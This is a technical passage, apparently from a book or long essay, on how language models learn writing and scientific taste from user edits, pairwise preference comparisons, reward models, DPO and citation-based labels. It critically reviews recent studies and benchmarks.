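Users of writing assistants correct drafts anyway, for their own purposes, so their edits cost the developer almost nothing. Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, introduced a framework for learning from them called PRELUDE. Their algorithm, CIPHER, leaves the model's weights alone and keeps written notes on what the user seems to like:

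1. When a request arrives, find the most similar past requests and the notes attached to them.
2. Merge those notes into one description of the user's preferences, and add it to the prompt.
3. Produce a draft, let the user edit it, and count how many word fragments the user inserted, deleted or replaced.
4. If the count is above a set limit, ask a language model what preference would explain the edits, and save its answer as a new note. Otherwise save the description that worked.

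The method can start from a single edit, and users can read and correct the notes. But the notes are in effect a rubric written by a model from behaviour, so they can include only what can be put into words.

Gao and colleagues tested CIPHER with GPT-4 as a simulated user, which edited drafts to fit a hidden list of preferences for each type of document. Over 200 rounds, the best versions reduced editing by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails, compared with no learning. CIPHER's notes were often wrong. For summaries of research papers, the hidden list included a tweet-like style with emojis. By round 20, the notes also listed a preference for bullet points, which was not on the hidden list and was still in the notes at round 193.

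### Three edits with two explanations

Such mistakes are easy to make, because a few edits usually have more than one explanation. Suppose Maya asks an assistant to tell her colleague Tom that she can't check his budget report by Friday. It drafts this:

> Hi Tom, I hope you're having a wonderful week! Unfortunately, I'm afraid I won't be able to check the budget report by Friday. The auditors are here until Thursday and need me for most of each day. I'd be more than happy to look at it on Monday if that would be helpful. Thanks again for all your hard work!

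Maya makes three edits:

| Draft | Maya's version |
|---|---|
| I hope you're having a wonderful week! | (deleted) |
| Unfortunately, I'm afraid I won't be able to check the budget report by Friday. | I can't check the budget report by Friday. |
| I'd be more than happy to look at it on Monday if that would be helpful. | I'll look at it on Monday. |

Each of Maya's edits shortened the email by removing a stock courtesy, so she may want short emails, or she may dislike stock courtesies and not care about length. The difference will matter when she asks for a condolence letter. An assistant that thinks she wants brevity will write two lines, but one that thinks she dislikes stock phrases could write a page of particular memories.

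A fourth edit, to the last line, could distinguish between the two explanations. If Maya just deletes "Thanks again for all your hard work!", the edit fits both. If she changes it to "Thanks for putting the travel costs on their own page, which saved me an hour," she removes a stock phrase but makes the email longer, which someone who only wanted short emails wouldn't do. If she instead cut the sentence about the auditors, that would suggest she wants shorter emails, since the sentence is plain information.

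The assistant can offer Maya a long, plain version and a short, effusive one and see which she picks, rather than wait for the right edit.

### What people leave unedited

If Maya leaves the sentence about the auditors alone, that is weaker evidence, because people leave in a lot that they wouldn't have written. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026) had 81 people write things like wedding vows and apology letters. Each person wrote some pieces alone and others by editing an AI draft. Editing moved the drafts towards the person's own style, but the results were still closer to the AI's style than to the person's unaided writing. The participants didn't seem to notice, and rated the edited texts as just as representative of themselves as the ones they wrote alone.

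A system that learned from those edits would therefore mistake much of its own style for the user's. The study may exaggerate the problem, because it measured style with software and had only two unaided texts per person, both from different writing tasks. Participants also reported correcting facts in about 31% of the edited documents. One changed "Zoom" to "WhatsApp video call", which a system could easily mistake for a stylistic preference.

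Some people hardly edit at all. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) describes a study in which writers could edit an AI paragraph until it reflected their opinion. Edits were much rarer and smaller than expected, so the researchers recorded only whether a writer had made any.

Asking users directly what they prefer can also give misleading answers. *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (Lai, Buçinca and colleagues, 2026) studied when people want an AI to draft something for them. The 50 participants ranked urgency as the most important factor, but it had no detectable effect on their choices.

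Later methods try to overcome the limits of edits. Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples*, objected that the assistant's draft influences what the user writes. In their method, PROSE, the user writes a separate version from scratch. The system describes the user's preferences, writes its own version from the description, compares it with the user's and revises the description, up to five times. It then drops any part of the description that the user's other texts don't support.

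They scored how well the results matched a simulated user's hidden preferences, from −2 to 2. CIPHER averaged 0.14 and PROSE 1.07. Putting the user's texts directly in the prompt scored 1.37, and adding PROSE's description raised this to 1.49. So the examples usually conveyed more than a description inferred from them, although with GPT-4o, the strongest model tested, the description did very slightly better. The drawback of using examples is that users have to write whole texts themselves, which is the work they wanted the assistant to do.

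In *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) studied how to train models on users' edits. A developer can treat the edited text as a demonstration, or combine it with the model's draft to form a preference pair. Demonstrations should work well when users fix everything they dislike. Preference pairs should be safer when users fix only some of it, because the edited text is then better than the draft but still not what they want.

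Their tests with simulated users partly supported this. For summaries, fine-tuning on texts from thorough editors reduced the later editing cost from 0.95 to 0.54, but texts from partial editors reduced it only to 0.93. Pairs from partial editors worked better than their texts, reducing it to 0.83, but pairs from thorough editors made the model worse than no training. Training on both texts and pairs worked best for summaries, reducing the cost to 0.21 with thorough editors and 0.36 with partial ones. For emails, training on pairs alone worked slightly better than training on both when editors were thorough, and much better when they were partial.

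### Real and simulated editors

Most of this evidence comes from language models playing the user. *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (Gröner and Chiou, June 2026) checked whether people would give the same results. An assistant summarised Wikipedia articles, and participants edited the summaries to suit an audience such as children watching television or busy managers. The assistant either learned nothing, had up to five earlier edits in its prompt, or kept a running list of inferred preferences.

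In a simulation with GPT-4o as the participant, both learning methods beat the baseline after a single edit, then stopped improving. With 30 people, putting earlier edits in the prompt produced no significant improvement between the first summary and the last. The running list did produce a significant improvement, but only eight people were in that group, and all of them seemed to be just cutting sentences. Gröner and Chiou didn't trust that result and, contrary to what the simulation suggested, concluded that neither method had been worth using.

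The simulated participants had a more extreme and consistent style than people did, which made their preferences easier to infer. Their edited summaries for children averaged 157 word fragments, while people's averaged 88. People mostly shortened the summaries, and the assistant handled this badly. For one user, its list correctly recorded that they had "shortened the summary significantly", but not the lengths, and later summaries were no shorter.

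The human experiment also has problems. Of 76 recruits, 12 didn't finish, and the researchers excluded 18 for working too fast and 16 for leaving the first summary unchanged. They had also told participants not to spend too long on each summary. But real users often rush too, and a method that works only when people edit carefully may not help them much.

Simulated users still help developers find bugs and discard weak methods before paying for a human study. Developers can make these users more realistic by having them accept mediocre drafts, cut more than they rephrase, and stop early. But to show that a method leaves people with less editing to do, developers need to test it with people who are editing for their own purposes. Gao and colleagues had three people edit CIPHER's summaries, but told them which preferences to apply.

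The simulated users in these studies follow written instructions, such as "bullet points, parallel structure, brief", so success with them doesn't show that edits can convey a preference that nobody can write down.

### Choosing the examples

There is little direct evidence on how to choose examples. But any set of examples fits many rules, so a good set should rule out as many of the wrong rules as possible.

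The examples should therefore differ in everything that doesn't matter. A set of condolence notes, for instance, should include a long one and a funny one. Wang and colleagues found some support for variety. When they chose examples on the same topic as the new text, their programs for guessing an email's author succeeded 36% of the time, down from 69%. But a measure based on countable features of style barely changed, so the drop may partly reflect how those programs use topic.

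Examples where an obvious rule gives the wrong answer teach more than typical ones. A model has already read plenty of ordinary condolence notes, so it can learn more from a good note to a woman whose late father walked out on the family. People are also more likely to disagree about such cases, so several people should check each example before it is used.

The most informative addition is often a near miss, an example that fails in only one respect. In 1970, Patrick Winston used near misses in a program that learned what an arch is from structures made of blocks. In one near miss, the two uprights touched, which showed that an arch needs a gap between them. For the condolence note, a good version might say that the colleague is sorry and will take Thursday's meeting. The near miss adds only "He was plainly a devoted father," so the praise must be what makes it worse. The model may learn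 from this pair never to praise the dead, so the set also needs a matching pair for the daughter who made peace with her father, in which the note with some kind words about him is better.

A prompt can include both a good note and a near miss, and label the one that fails. Developers' behaviour specifications use paired examples too. Training on preference pairs can use the near miss as the rejected answer, whereas ordinary fine-tuning would teach the model to imitate it. DITTO's rejected answers are less informative than near misses because they differ from the demonstration in many ways at once. A draft and the user's light edit of it come closer to the ideal pair, since they differ only where the user changed something.

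## Teaching by comparisons

Demonstrations and near misses have to come from someone who can write them. Many people who recognise good work can't produce it, but they can still say which of two attempts is better. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used such comparisons to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. It took about 900 comparisons and less than an hour.

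A person can't easily demonstrate a backflip in the robot's body, and a formula that rewards one is hard to write. The researchers instead watched pairs of video clips, each a second or two long, and picked the better one. They trained a reward model on these choices, used it to improve the robot's policy, and then compared new clips from the improved policy. For most of the standard robot tasks, they hired contractors who didn't know how the algorithm worked to make the choices. On these tasks, human choices were 50% to 100% as useful as those of a program that always knew which clip was better.

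### Why choosing is easier

A rater who scores outputs has to apply a consistent scale. If she gives a poem 7 out of 10 in the morning, she should give an equally good poem a 7 in the afternoon, and her colleagues should mean the same thing by a 7. Comparing two outputs doesn't require such a scale, because each output is the reference point for the other. *UniCreative* (2026) makes this argument for creative writing and adds that comparisons remove some of the variation that comes from the request. For example, a passable poem may be impressive if it is about tax law, but a rater who compares two poems about tax law doesn't have to decide how much credit to give for the difficult subject.

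Christiano and colleagues found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores. They also tested both as training data, using scores from the simulator. Comparisons worked much better for the robots, but neither was reliably better for video games.

Comparing examples is also easier than writing one or describing what makes one good. In *Lecture 8* of his course on the subject, Nathan Lambert shows two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, each by a different AI system, and asks which is better. Most people could choose within a minute, but they would need longer to write a better poem, and longer still to state a standard that would also work for the next pair.

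However, each comparison carries little information. It records which of two poems someone preferred, but not why or by how much. In the DITTO study, a model learned less from 500 comparisons than from four demonstrations. So developers usually need many comparisons, and a way to use them to score outputs that nobody has compared.

### From choices to scores

The usual way is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Give each output a positive number, its strength *s*, and assume that the chance of someone choosing A over B is A's share of the total:

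P(A preferred to B) = *s*A / (*s*A + *s*B)

An output with strength 3 beats one with strength 1 three times out of four. A neural network can produce any number, including negative ones, so developers treat its score *r* as the logarithm of the strength, which makes *s* = exp(*r*). Substituting this and dividing the top and bottom by exp(*r*A) gives the form that reward models use:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*A − *r*B)))

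Suppose the reward model scores one condolence note 1.2 and another 0.4. The difference is 0.8, and exp(−0.8) is about 0.45, so the model predicts that people will choose the first note with probability 1/(1 + 0.45), or about 0.69.

Training compares this prediction with the rater's choice. The *loss* is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that choice. It is −ln 0.69, or 0.37, if the rater chose the first note, and −ln 0.31, or 1.17, if she chose the second. The training program adjusts the model's weights to reduce the loss, which raises the chosen note's score and lowers the other's. The push on the scores is stronger when the choice was less expected. In this example, its strength is 0.69 if she chose the second note and 0.31 if she chose the first. Elo ratings in chess work in much the same way, and a score gap of 0.8 equals about 139 Elo points.

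A score of 1.2 means nothing by itself, because only the difference between two answers' scores matters. Adding 10 to both scores would leave that difference unchanged. Raters normally compare answers to the same request, so we also can't tell from their choices whether a eulogy that scores 1.2 is as good as a limerick that scores 1.2.

The formula assumes that one scale explains everyone's choices. If A scores 0.8 higher than B and B scores 0.8 higher than C, then A must score 1.6 higher than C, and people should choose A over C 83% of the time. Real choices may not follow this pattern. One way to derive the formula is to assume that how much a person likes an output equals its true score plus random noise of a particular shape. The *Conclusion* of a Stanford textbook on learning from preferences points out that such assumptions about human cognition may not hold in practice.

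Bradley–Terry suits tournaments, in which each player meets many others, but a given answer from a language model may appear in only one comparison. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) show mathematically in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* that reward models based on neural networks can still converge on the right scores. A network scores texts by their features, so a choice between two notes also affects the scores of similar notes, though the network may pick the wrong features.

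Raters also make mistakes. Under the plain formula, a rater almost never chooses an output that scores 5 points lower, so a single careless click produces a loss of about 5. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people choose at random 10% of the time, which reduces that loss to about 2.9.

### From pairs to a trained model

Lambert's textbook, the RLHF Book, traces the standard procedure for language models to OpenAI's InstructGPT in 2022. (RLHF is short for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) It describes preference training as now only one stage among several, largely concerned with style and "subtle human preferences that are hard to quantify". In outline, a developer does the following:

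1. Fine-tune a model on demonstrations, so that it answers requests sensibly.
2. Sample at least two answers to each request. If they are nearly identical, the choice is mostly noise, and if one is obviously broken, the pair teaches little about taste.
3. Choose the raters and write their instructions.
4. Collect the choices, with the answers in random order. Have several people judge some of the same pairs, to see how much they disagree.
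5. Train the reward model, usually a copy of the fine-tuned model that outputs a single number instead of text. Keep some pairs aside and check how often it predicts them.
6. Train the policy to write answers that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for drifting from the model it started as.

The penalty is there because the reward model learned from answers like those of the starting model. As the policy moves away from them, its scores become less reliable, and the policy may find answers that score well for bad reasons (over-optimisation, which a later section covers). For each answer, the developer replaces the score *r* with:

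*r* − β × ln(probability under the policy / probability under the starting model)

The number β sets how strong the penalty is. Suppose β is 0.1 and the policy has become 20 times as likely as the starting model to write a particular note. The penalty is then 0.1 × ln 20, or about 0.3, so a note with a score of 1.2 counts as about 0.9. The policy drifts too far from the starting model if β is too small, and hardly learns anything if β is too large.

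A common method compares each of these scores with the average for a group of answers to the same request. If four notes score 1.2, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, the average is 0.6. Training then makes the first note more likely and the last two less likely, and leaves the second alone. This method never compares a eulogy with a limerick, so it doesn't matter that their scores aren't on a common scale.

Developers may also have to return to step 2 during training. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their comparisons at the start, the reward model sometimes learned only part of the task. In the video game Pong, this produced a policy that avoided losing points but didn't score any, so the same rally went on and on.

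### The shortcut

Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced *direct preference optimisation*, or DPO, in 2023. It trains the policy on the pairs without a separate reward model. DITTO used DPO in the last step of its cycle.

It relies on a mathematical fact about the penalty. For any reward model, the policy that scores best after the penalty has an exact formula. It takes the starting model's probability for each answer, multiplies it by exp(*r*/β), and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Working backwards from a policy, the score it implicitly gives an answer is therefore:

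*r* = β × ln(probability under the policy / probability under the starting model) + a constant

The constant is the same for every answer to a given request. Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between two scores, so the constant cancels. The policy's own probabilities can then replace the reward model's scores.

Let β be 0.1 again, and suppose the policy is now 20 times as likely as the starting model to write the chosen note and a fifth as likely to write the rejected one. The first ratio is 100 times the second, and ln 100 is about 4.6, so the gap in implied scores is 0.46. The predicted probability of the rater's choice is 0.61 and the loss is 0.49. Further training would widen the gap. For the predicted probability to reach 0.69, the first ratio would have to be about 3,000 times the second. In a note of 300 words, making each word about 3% more likely is enough to produce a change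 that large.

DPO is simpler and takes less compute than the full procedure. Its main weakness is that the policy learns from a fixed set of pairs, which may become less like its own writing as training continues. It also leaves the developer without a separate scorer to test or reuse. Repeating the process in rounds with new pairs helps with the first problem. In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) have the current policy write two new answers to each request and an AI judge choose between them. They keep a pair only if the judge picks the same answer in either order, run DPO on these pairs, and start again. The new pairs need no human raters, but they reflect the AI judge's taste.

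### Choosing the raters

The reward model learns the raters' taste, so choosing the raters is probably the most important decision in the procedure. Their pay and patience matter too, but it is harder to decide whether they should be experts or ordinary users.

The imitations of famous authors show how much depends on who makes the choices. Experts thought the prompted AI passages better written 27% of the time, and lay readers 57%. A reward model trained on the experts' choices would learn to avoid that kind of AI prose, while one trained on lay readers' choices would learn to favour it. If half the choices came from each group, the AI passages would win 42% of the time, which matches neither group's preference. They would win more than half the time once lay readers made up more than about 77% of the pool. A developer who hired whoever was available could easily exceed that share.

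Some companies pay professionals for their judgement. The Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* (2026) profiles reporters who have done such work, one of them for Meta. Hiring journalists makes sense if the goal is good journalism, but the person receiving a reply may be a better judge of its tact than a professional writer.

Instructions also shape the choices. In one of Christiano's robot tasks, the team told raters to prefer clips in which the robot was standing upright, and the human choices then worked better than those of a program that knew the true score. A developer who can state part of the target should probably put it in the instructions. But detailed instructions and long training can replace the raters' taste with the developer's. If raters spend a day learning to agree with a guide, the guide accounts for part of their agreement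 afterwards.

### Ties

Developers often force raters to pick a winner, or throw away the pairs that raters call equal. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) argues that this wastes expensive judgements. When good readers can't choose between two notes, developers learn that the notes should get similar scores.

How a developer records ties also changes what the reward model learns. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (Liu, Ge and Zhu, 2024) stresses that the model learns how far apart two outputs score as well as which one scores higher. Suppose 100 people compare two notes, and 47 choose the first, 21 choose the second and 32 call it a tie. If the developer discards the ties, the first note wins 69% of the time and the gap in scores is 0.8. If each tie counts as half a vote for each note, the first wins 63% and the gap falls to 0.53. Extensions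 of Bradley–Terry avoid this problem by giving ties their own probability, which is highest when the scores are equal.

A rater may also be unable to compare two outputs. A funny condolence note might suit one family and a solemn one another, but that doesn't make them equally good for any particular family. Christiano and colleagues gave raters separate buttons for "equally good" and "can't compare". They counted "equally good" as half a vote for each output and left out the pairs that raters couldn't compare. For taste and tact, "I can't say without knowing more" may be the most useful answer, because it shows that the request lacks context the judgement depends on.

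### What a single score loses

The Bradley–Terry model treats disagreement between raters as chance. The RLHF Book gives two example replies to someone who is panicking about a presentation tomorrow. One bluntly tells them to practise, sleep and stop overthinking it. The other says that it sounds stressful, suggests one practice run, and gives them permission to rest. If half the raters always prefer the blunt reply and half always prefer the warm one, the reward model will give both the same score, just as it would if no rater had a preference. Training then doesn't reward the policy for finding out which kind of person is asking.

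Developers can detect this if they record who made each choice. They can then train a separate reward model for each group, or give one model some information about the user. Treating groups separately worked well for the four Reddit communities in Spangher's study. But smaller groups supply fewer pairs, and people in the same group still differ.

A single score also merges different qualities. A warm reply with a mistake and a cold but accurate one might both get 0.8. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) tested reward models on six dimensions of preference and found that they often perform poorly on several of them. Writing seems especially hard. In *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of diverse preferences, standard reward models had to pick the preferred answer from several, and the best results were 56% for chat and 45% for writing.

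### Testing reward models on taste alone

Reward models score well on most tests, but on many of them a model can do well by spotting factual errors, unsafe advice or ignored instructions. *Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces WritingPreferenceBench, a test meant to leave taste as the only way to choose between the two answers in each pair. It was first released in October 2025 and has 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs, covering 51 kinds of writing from eulogies to science fiction.

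Twenty language models wrote the texts. The team first removed about 15% of them for serious grammatical errors, factual problems or clear departures from the request. After eight hours of training, eleven annotators then scored texts from 0 to 3, where 2 meant competent but predictable and 3 meant creative enough to publish. A pair entered the test only if at least two of three annotators agreed on which text was better, the scores differed by at least a point, and the lengths weren't too different. So even this benchmark of comparisons was built from scores, and the annotators' guide already described part of their taste. The texts were also only loosely matched for length, since the preferred English texts varied in length about three times as much as the others.

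Standard reward models chose the preferred text 52.7% of the time on average, and AI judges did so 53.9% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. The team also tested reward models that write out their reasoning before they choose. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | Type | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | Standard reward model | 53.1% | 52.0% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | Standard reward model | 62.6% | 55.6% |
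| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B | Reasoning reward model | 56.8% | 50.3% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B | Reasoning reward model | 62.5% | 62.6% |
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B | Reasoning reward model | 81.8% | 73.3% |
| OpenAI o3 | AI judge | 48.1% | 42.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | AI judge | 65.7% | 62.7% |
| Doubao 1.5 Pro | AI judge | 68.7% | 62.5% |

*Beyond Correctness* highlights the 81.8% figure and suggests that judging taste may require explicit reasoning. That conclusion seems too strong, because the figure comes from one model in one language. The other five reasoning results range from 50.3% to 73.3%. Among the general AI judges, those that reason at length did no better than the rest.

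The 81.8% also didn't hold up when Xu and colleagues ran the same model on the English pairs. It scored 59.8%, although their result for the smaller DeepSeek-based model was within a point of the original. They don't explain the difference, but the order of the answers may have contributed, since they found that swapping it changed this model's score on another benchmark by 12 points. Their own system, which writes a rubric for each request and then judges by it, had the best result in their comparison, at 63.2%.

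The paper also emphasizes how unstable the models are. On Chinese poetry, one standard reward model scored 18% and another scored 82%. But nearly all the scores in that category are multiples of one eleventh, so it seems to contain only eleven pairs, of which those two models would have got two and nine right. The averages are much more reliable than the scores for small genres.

### Newer judges

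Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, tested seven AI models on 263 of the pairs, in both orders. The models averaged 57.8%. Qwen3-32B did best, with 63.9% in reasoning mode and about two points less without it. GPT-5.2, a much stronger model in general, got 52.7%. Giving the models a rubric made almost no difference on average, though it raised GPT-5.2 to 57.2%. Stronger models have come out since.

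Many of the verdicts depended on which text came first. Reversing the order changed the choice in 10.6% of pairs for the steadiest judge, Kimi-K2.6, and in 78.7% for GPT-4o-mini. A judge that changes its choice is right in one order and wrong in the other, so those pairs count as half right. Some judges do better when those pairs are excluded. DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed its choice in 62% of pairs, but its score of 58.4% implies that it was right about 72% of the time on the rest. The same calculation gives only 57% for Kimi-K2.6. Developers who use AI judges to label pairs should therefore show them each pair in both orders and drop the inconsistent answers, though a consistent judge can still have poor taste.

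The highest possible score is unclear. Only two of the three annotators had to agree on a pair, so even a careful reader would sometimes disagree with the label. But the results so far are poor enough that we can't assume a reward model has learned taste just because it does well on general tests.

### Reward models that give reasons

On other benchmarks, the evidence that reasoning helps is mixed. In *RMGAP*, a standard reward model reached 67.7% on writing, while a reasoning model that was good at other tasks reached 62.4%. One possible explanation in the paper is that longer texts vary more in formatting and phrasing, which may distract a model that reasons about them. *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that on LitBench, a set of story pairs with labels from Reddit votes, an older standard reward model scored 69.8% and a 14-billion-weight reasoning model scored 65.1%.

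*EnGRICH* also identifies a weakness in how developers train reasoning models. Training normally rewards a model whenever its final choice matches the human one. With only two choices, a model can reason badly and still be right half the time, and training then reinforces the bad reasoning. In one version of the system without a direct reward for sound reasoning, about 26% of correct choices came with arguments that largely failed to match those of human critics. Adding the reward reduced this to 17%. An AI judge compared the arguments, so these figures are approximate.

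The best evidence in favour of reasoning comes from a storytelling system that researchers at Alibaba described in January 2026. Li, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Creativity*, wanted a reward model that could explain why one continuation of a story is better than another. They had more than 4,000 pairs with screenwriters' choices but no reasons, so they produced the reasons afterwards:

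1. Gemini 2.5 Pro analysed each pair on matters such as coherence, originality and emotional engagement, then chose a winner. It did this with the stories in both orders.
2. The team kept a pair only if both of Gemini's choices matched the screenwriter's. About 1,400 pairs survived, roughly a third.
3. They fine-tuned a smaller model to write these analyses and choices.
4. They then used reinforcement learning on the remaining pairs, and on additional pairs where several AI models all agreed in both orders. The model earned +1 for the right choice and −1 for the wrong one. Confident mistakes and hesitant successes counted for more, and confident successes for less.

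The largest version chose correctly 68.3% of the time on 500 new pairs that screenwriters had judged. A Bradley–Terry reward model built on the same language model scored 54.1%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 60.0% and Claude Sonnet 4 62.0%. Fine-tuning alone gave 63.1%, so reinforcement learning added about five points.

The team then used the reward model to train a story writer. The reward model compares stories and doesn't give scores, so for each group of attempts they picked one at random as the reference. An attempt earned +1 if the reward model preferred it to the reference and −1 otherwise. People compared the resulting stories on 300 new prompts:

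| The trained writer against | Won | Tied | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same writer before reinforcement learning | 72.4% | 10.1% | 17.5% |
| A writer trained with the Bradley–Terry reward model | 66.8% | 12.3% | 20.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.1% | 15.5% | 25.4% |

The second comparison isn't quite fair to Bradley–Terry, because the writer trained with it also lacked the special weighting of mistakes and successes. When the team gave both writers the same weighting, people still preferred the one trained with the reasoning reward model 62.7% of the time.

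These are large improvements, and better stories are stronger evidence than better predictions on a benchmark. But Gemini wrote the explanations, and the reinforcement learning checked only the choices. The explanations may be plausible but wrong, like the reasons Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers gave, and the screenwriters may have liked a story for reasons that appear nowhere in the analyses.

It is also unclear how much of the training data reflects the screenwriters' taste. The main text of *Rewarding Creativity* says that screenwriters labelled the original pairs, but an appendix attributes the preference data first to AI models and then to a combination of human and AI judgements. Pairs on which several AI models agree are likely to be the easy ones, where one story is better in ways that AI systems already recognise. To teach a model something that current AI systems don't recognise,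 a developer will still need people to judge the hard pairs.

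## Learning from judgements people have already made

People have already judged many hard pairs without a developer asking them to, for instance by citing papers, accepting articles or voting on forum posts. A developer can use these *found* judgements as labels instead of paying raters for *elicited* ones. CreativePreferences consists entirely of found judgements, and chat users' thumbs-up clicks are found judgements too. Sometimes a later outcome, such as whether a piece of software worked, can serve as the label.

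### Teaching a model from citations

In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) used citations to train one model to judge research and another to propose it. They define scientific taste as the ability to judge and propose ideas that could have a large long-term impact. They call their method *reinforcement learning from community feedback*.

Raw citation counts are poor labels because older papers have had longer to collect citations and some fields cite more than others. Tong and colleagues therefore paired papers from the same subfield and a similar date, drawing on 2.1 million arXiv preprints from 2024 or earlier. They kept a pair only if the difference in citations was at least 8 and at least 30% of the higher count. This rule excludes a pair with 100 and 80 citations, for example, because the difference is only 20% of the higher count. The process gave 720,341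 pairs, 83% of them in physics.

The judge is a language model that reads the titles, abstracts and dates of two papers, reasons in writing, and predicts which has more citations. In training, it made eight attempts at each pair, and each attempt scored 1 if right and 0 if wrong. In one example, it correctly picked a paper on a training algorithm over one on generating training data. Its written reasoning was that data methods go out of date faster.

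The table shows results for a judge with 30 billion weights. An answer counts as correct only if the judge picks the right paper in both orders, so guessing would score 25%.

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Papers up to 2024, all fields | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Papers from 2025 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Mathematics, after training on computer science only | 79.9% | 83.3% |
| Physics, after training on computer science only | 64.4% | 70.9% |
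| Other fields, after training on computer science only | 63.9% | 71.2% |
| Biology preprints | 65.0% | 70.6% |
| Review scores at ICLR, a machine-learning conference | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Online attention | 78.1% | 86.3% |

These figures come from a revised version of the study. In the March 2026 original, Tong and colleagues reported 80.6% on the main test, 78.2% on later papers and 87.7% on review scores.

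The gain was just as large for papers from the last months of 2025, which the original model can't have seen because it was released before they came out. But Tong and colleagues counted those papers' citations in July 2026, so the test measures early popularity, not lasting influence. Transfer between fields was weaker. Training on computer science alone gave roughly a third to a half of the gain from training on every field, though it also used only about a tenth of the data.

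The review-score test was fairly easy because it used only papers near the top and bottom of each year's ratings. On the main test, GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% without special training, so the judge's lead over a strong general model is small.

Tong and colleagues then used a smaller version of the judge to train a model that proposes research. The model read a well-cited paper from 2025 and wrote eight follow-up ideas, each with a title and an abstract. The judge compared every idea with the other seven, and each idea's reward was the share of comparisons it won, so an idea that beat five of the others received a reward of 5/7.

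Three AI models tested the result by voting on which of two ideas would collect more citations. They chose the trained model's idea over the untrained model's 81.5% of the time, and 83.0% of the time when the starting paper was published after the training period. The trained model's ideas also beat the three voting models' own ideas 54.2% of the time, although they usually lost to Gemini 3 Pro's.

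### Fame, fashion and AI judges

Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) point out in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* that citations build up over years and reflect the prestige of the journal and the authors' networks as well as the merit of the idea. Tong's judge isn't given names or journals, but it could learn how abstracts from famous groups tend to read. To check this, Tong and colleagues tested it on 541 pairs in which the same computer scientist had worked on both papers. Training still improved accuracy by about as much as before, so the fame of individual authors can't explain most of the gain.

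Fashion is harder to rule out as an explanation for the gains. A judge that predicts citations has to predict which topics other researchers will take up, and a model that learns to score well with it will probably propose work on popular topics. The gains held up on 245 pairs of papers on closely related topics, but even papers on the same topic can differ in how fashionable their methods are.

The evidence about the proposed ideas is much weaker than the evidence about judging papers, because nobody carried the ideas out and the AI voters answered the same question, in the same words, as the judge had during training. When Tong and colleagues repeated the experiment with a judge not trained on citations, the model still beat its starting point 73.0% of the time, and 70.5% with later papers. So most of the improvement came from learning to produce ideas that a language model prefers, and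 citations added a smaller amount. The voters' majority did pick the more cited of two real papers 84.4% of the time, which gives some support to their judgement, but the abstracts of real papers describe finished work rather than untested ideas.

*HindSight* (Jiang, 2026) gives a reason to distrust AI judges of research ideas. A language model wrote 100 ideas after reading relevant papers from before June 2023, and another 100 from a topic name alone. Jiang then searched 27,589 papers from the next 30 months for close matches, and scored each idea by the citations and venue of its best match. An AI judge rated the two sets almost equally, at 7.44 and 7.40 out of 10, but the ideas based on reading scored 2.5 times as high against the later papers. Among the ideas based on reading, those that the judge considered more novel tended to score lower against the later papers (a correlation of −0.29).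 The judge gave 8 out of 10 to one vague proposal for a game-theoretic framework that matched none of the later papers.

Jiang's method penalises ideas that are ahead of their time, and Jiang tested only one AI judge. The model that wrote the ideas was trained on text up to December 2023, which may have included some of the "future" papers. But the same model wrote both sets of ideas, so this probably doesn't explain the difference between them.

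Gong and colleagues prefer publication decisions to citations as training labels. They reduced social science articles to short pitches, without methods or results, and trained models to predict which of four journal tiers each article was published in. Guessing would score 25%. The best model for each field scored from 55.0% in public administration to 85.5% in psychology. In management, the best model scored 59.2%, while the majority vote of a panel of 48 journal editors and board members was right 41.6% of the time.

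This result doesn't show that the model has better taste than the editors, because it had learned from 4,479 labelled pitches, while each editor rated eight and didn't see the methods and results that editors normally rely on. The model may also have learned which topics the leading journals tend to publish. Found labels also go out of date. A model trained on articles from 2015 to 2020 scored 46.7% on recent ones, while the same model trained on newer data scored 58.3%. The older model rated too many pitches as exceptional because the journals' standards had risen.

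A scientist who uses the system may also have different taste from their field. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, asked seven researchers in quantum algorithms to choose between research proposals, and two of them made opposite choices on the same pairs. The system learned from 15 choices per researcher and then predicted ten more for each. Its score, which gives more weight to confident choices, was 0.693, or 0.644 when it started from Tong's citation judge. The system's general starting model had already scored 0.680 before learning anything about the individuals. The difference between 0.680 and 0.693 is about one of the 70 test choices, so the study gives stronger evidence that researchers' tastes differ than that a system can learn those differences.

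### When longer posts collect more votes

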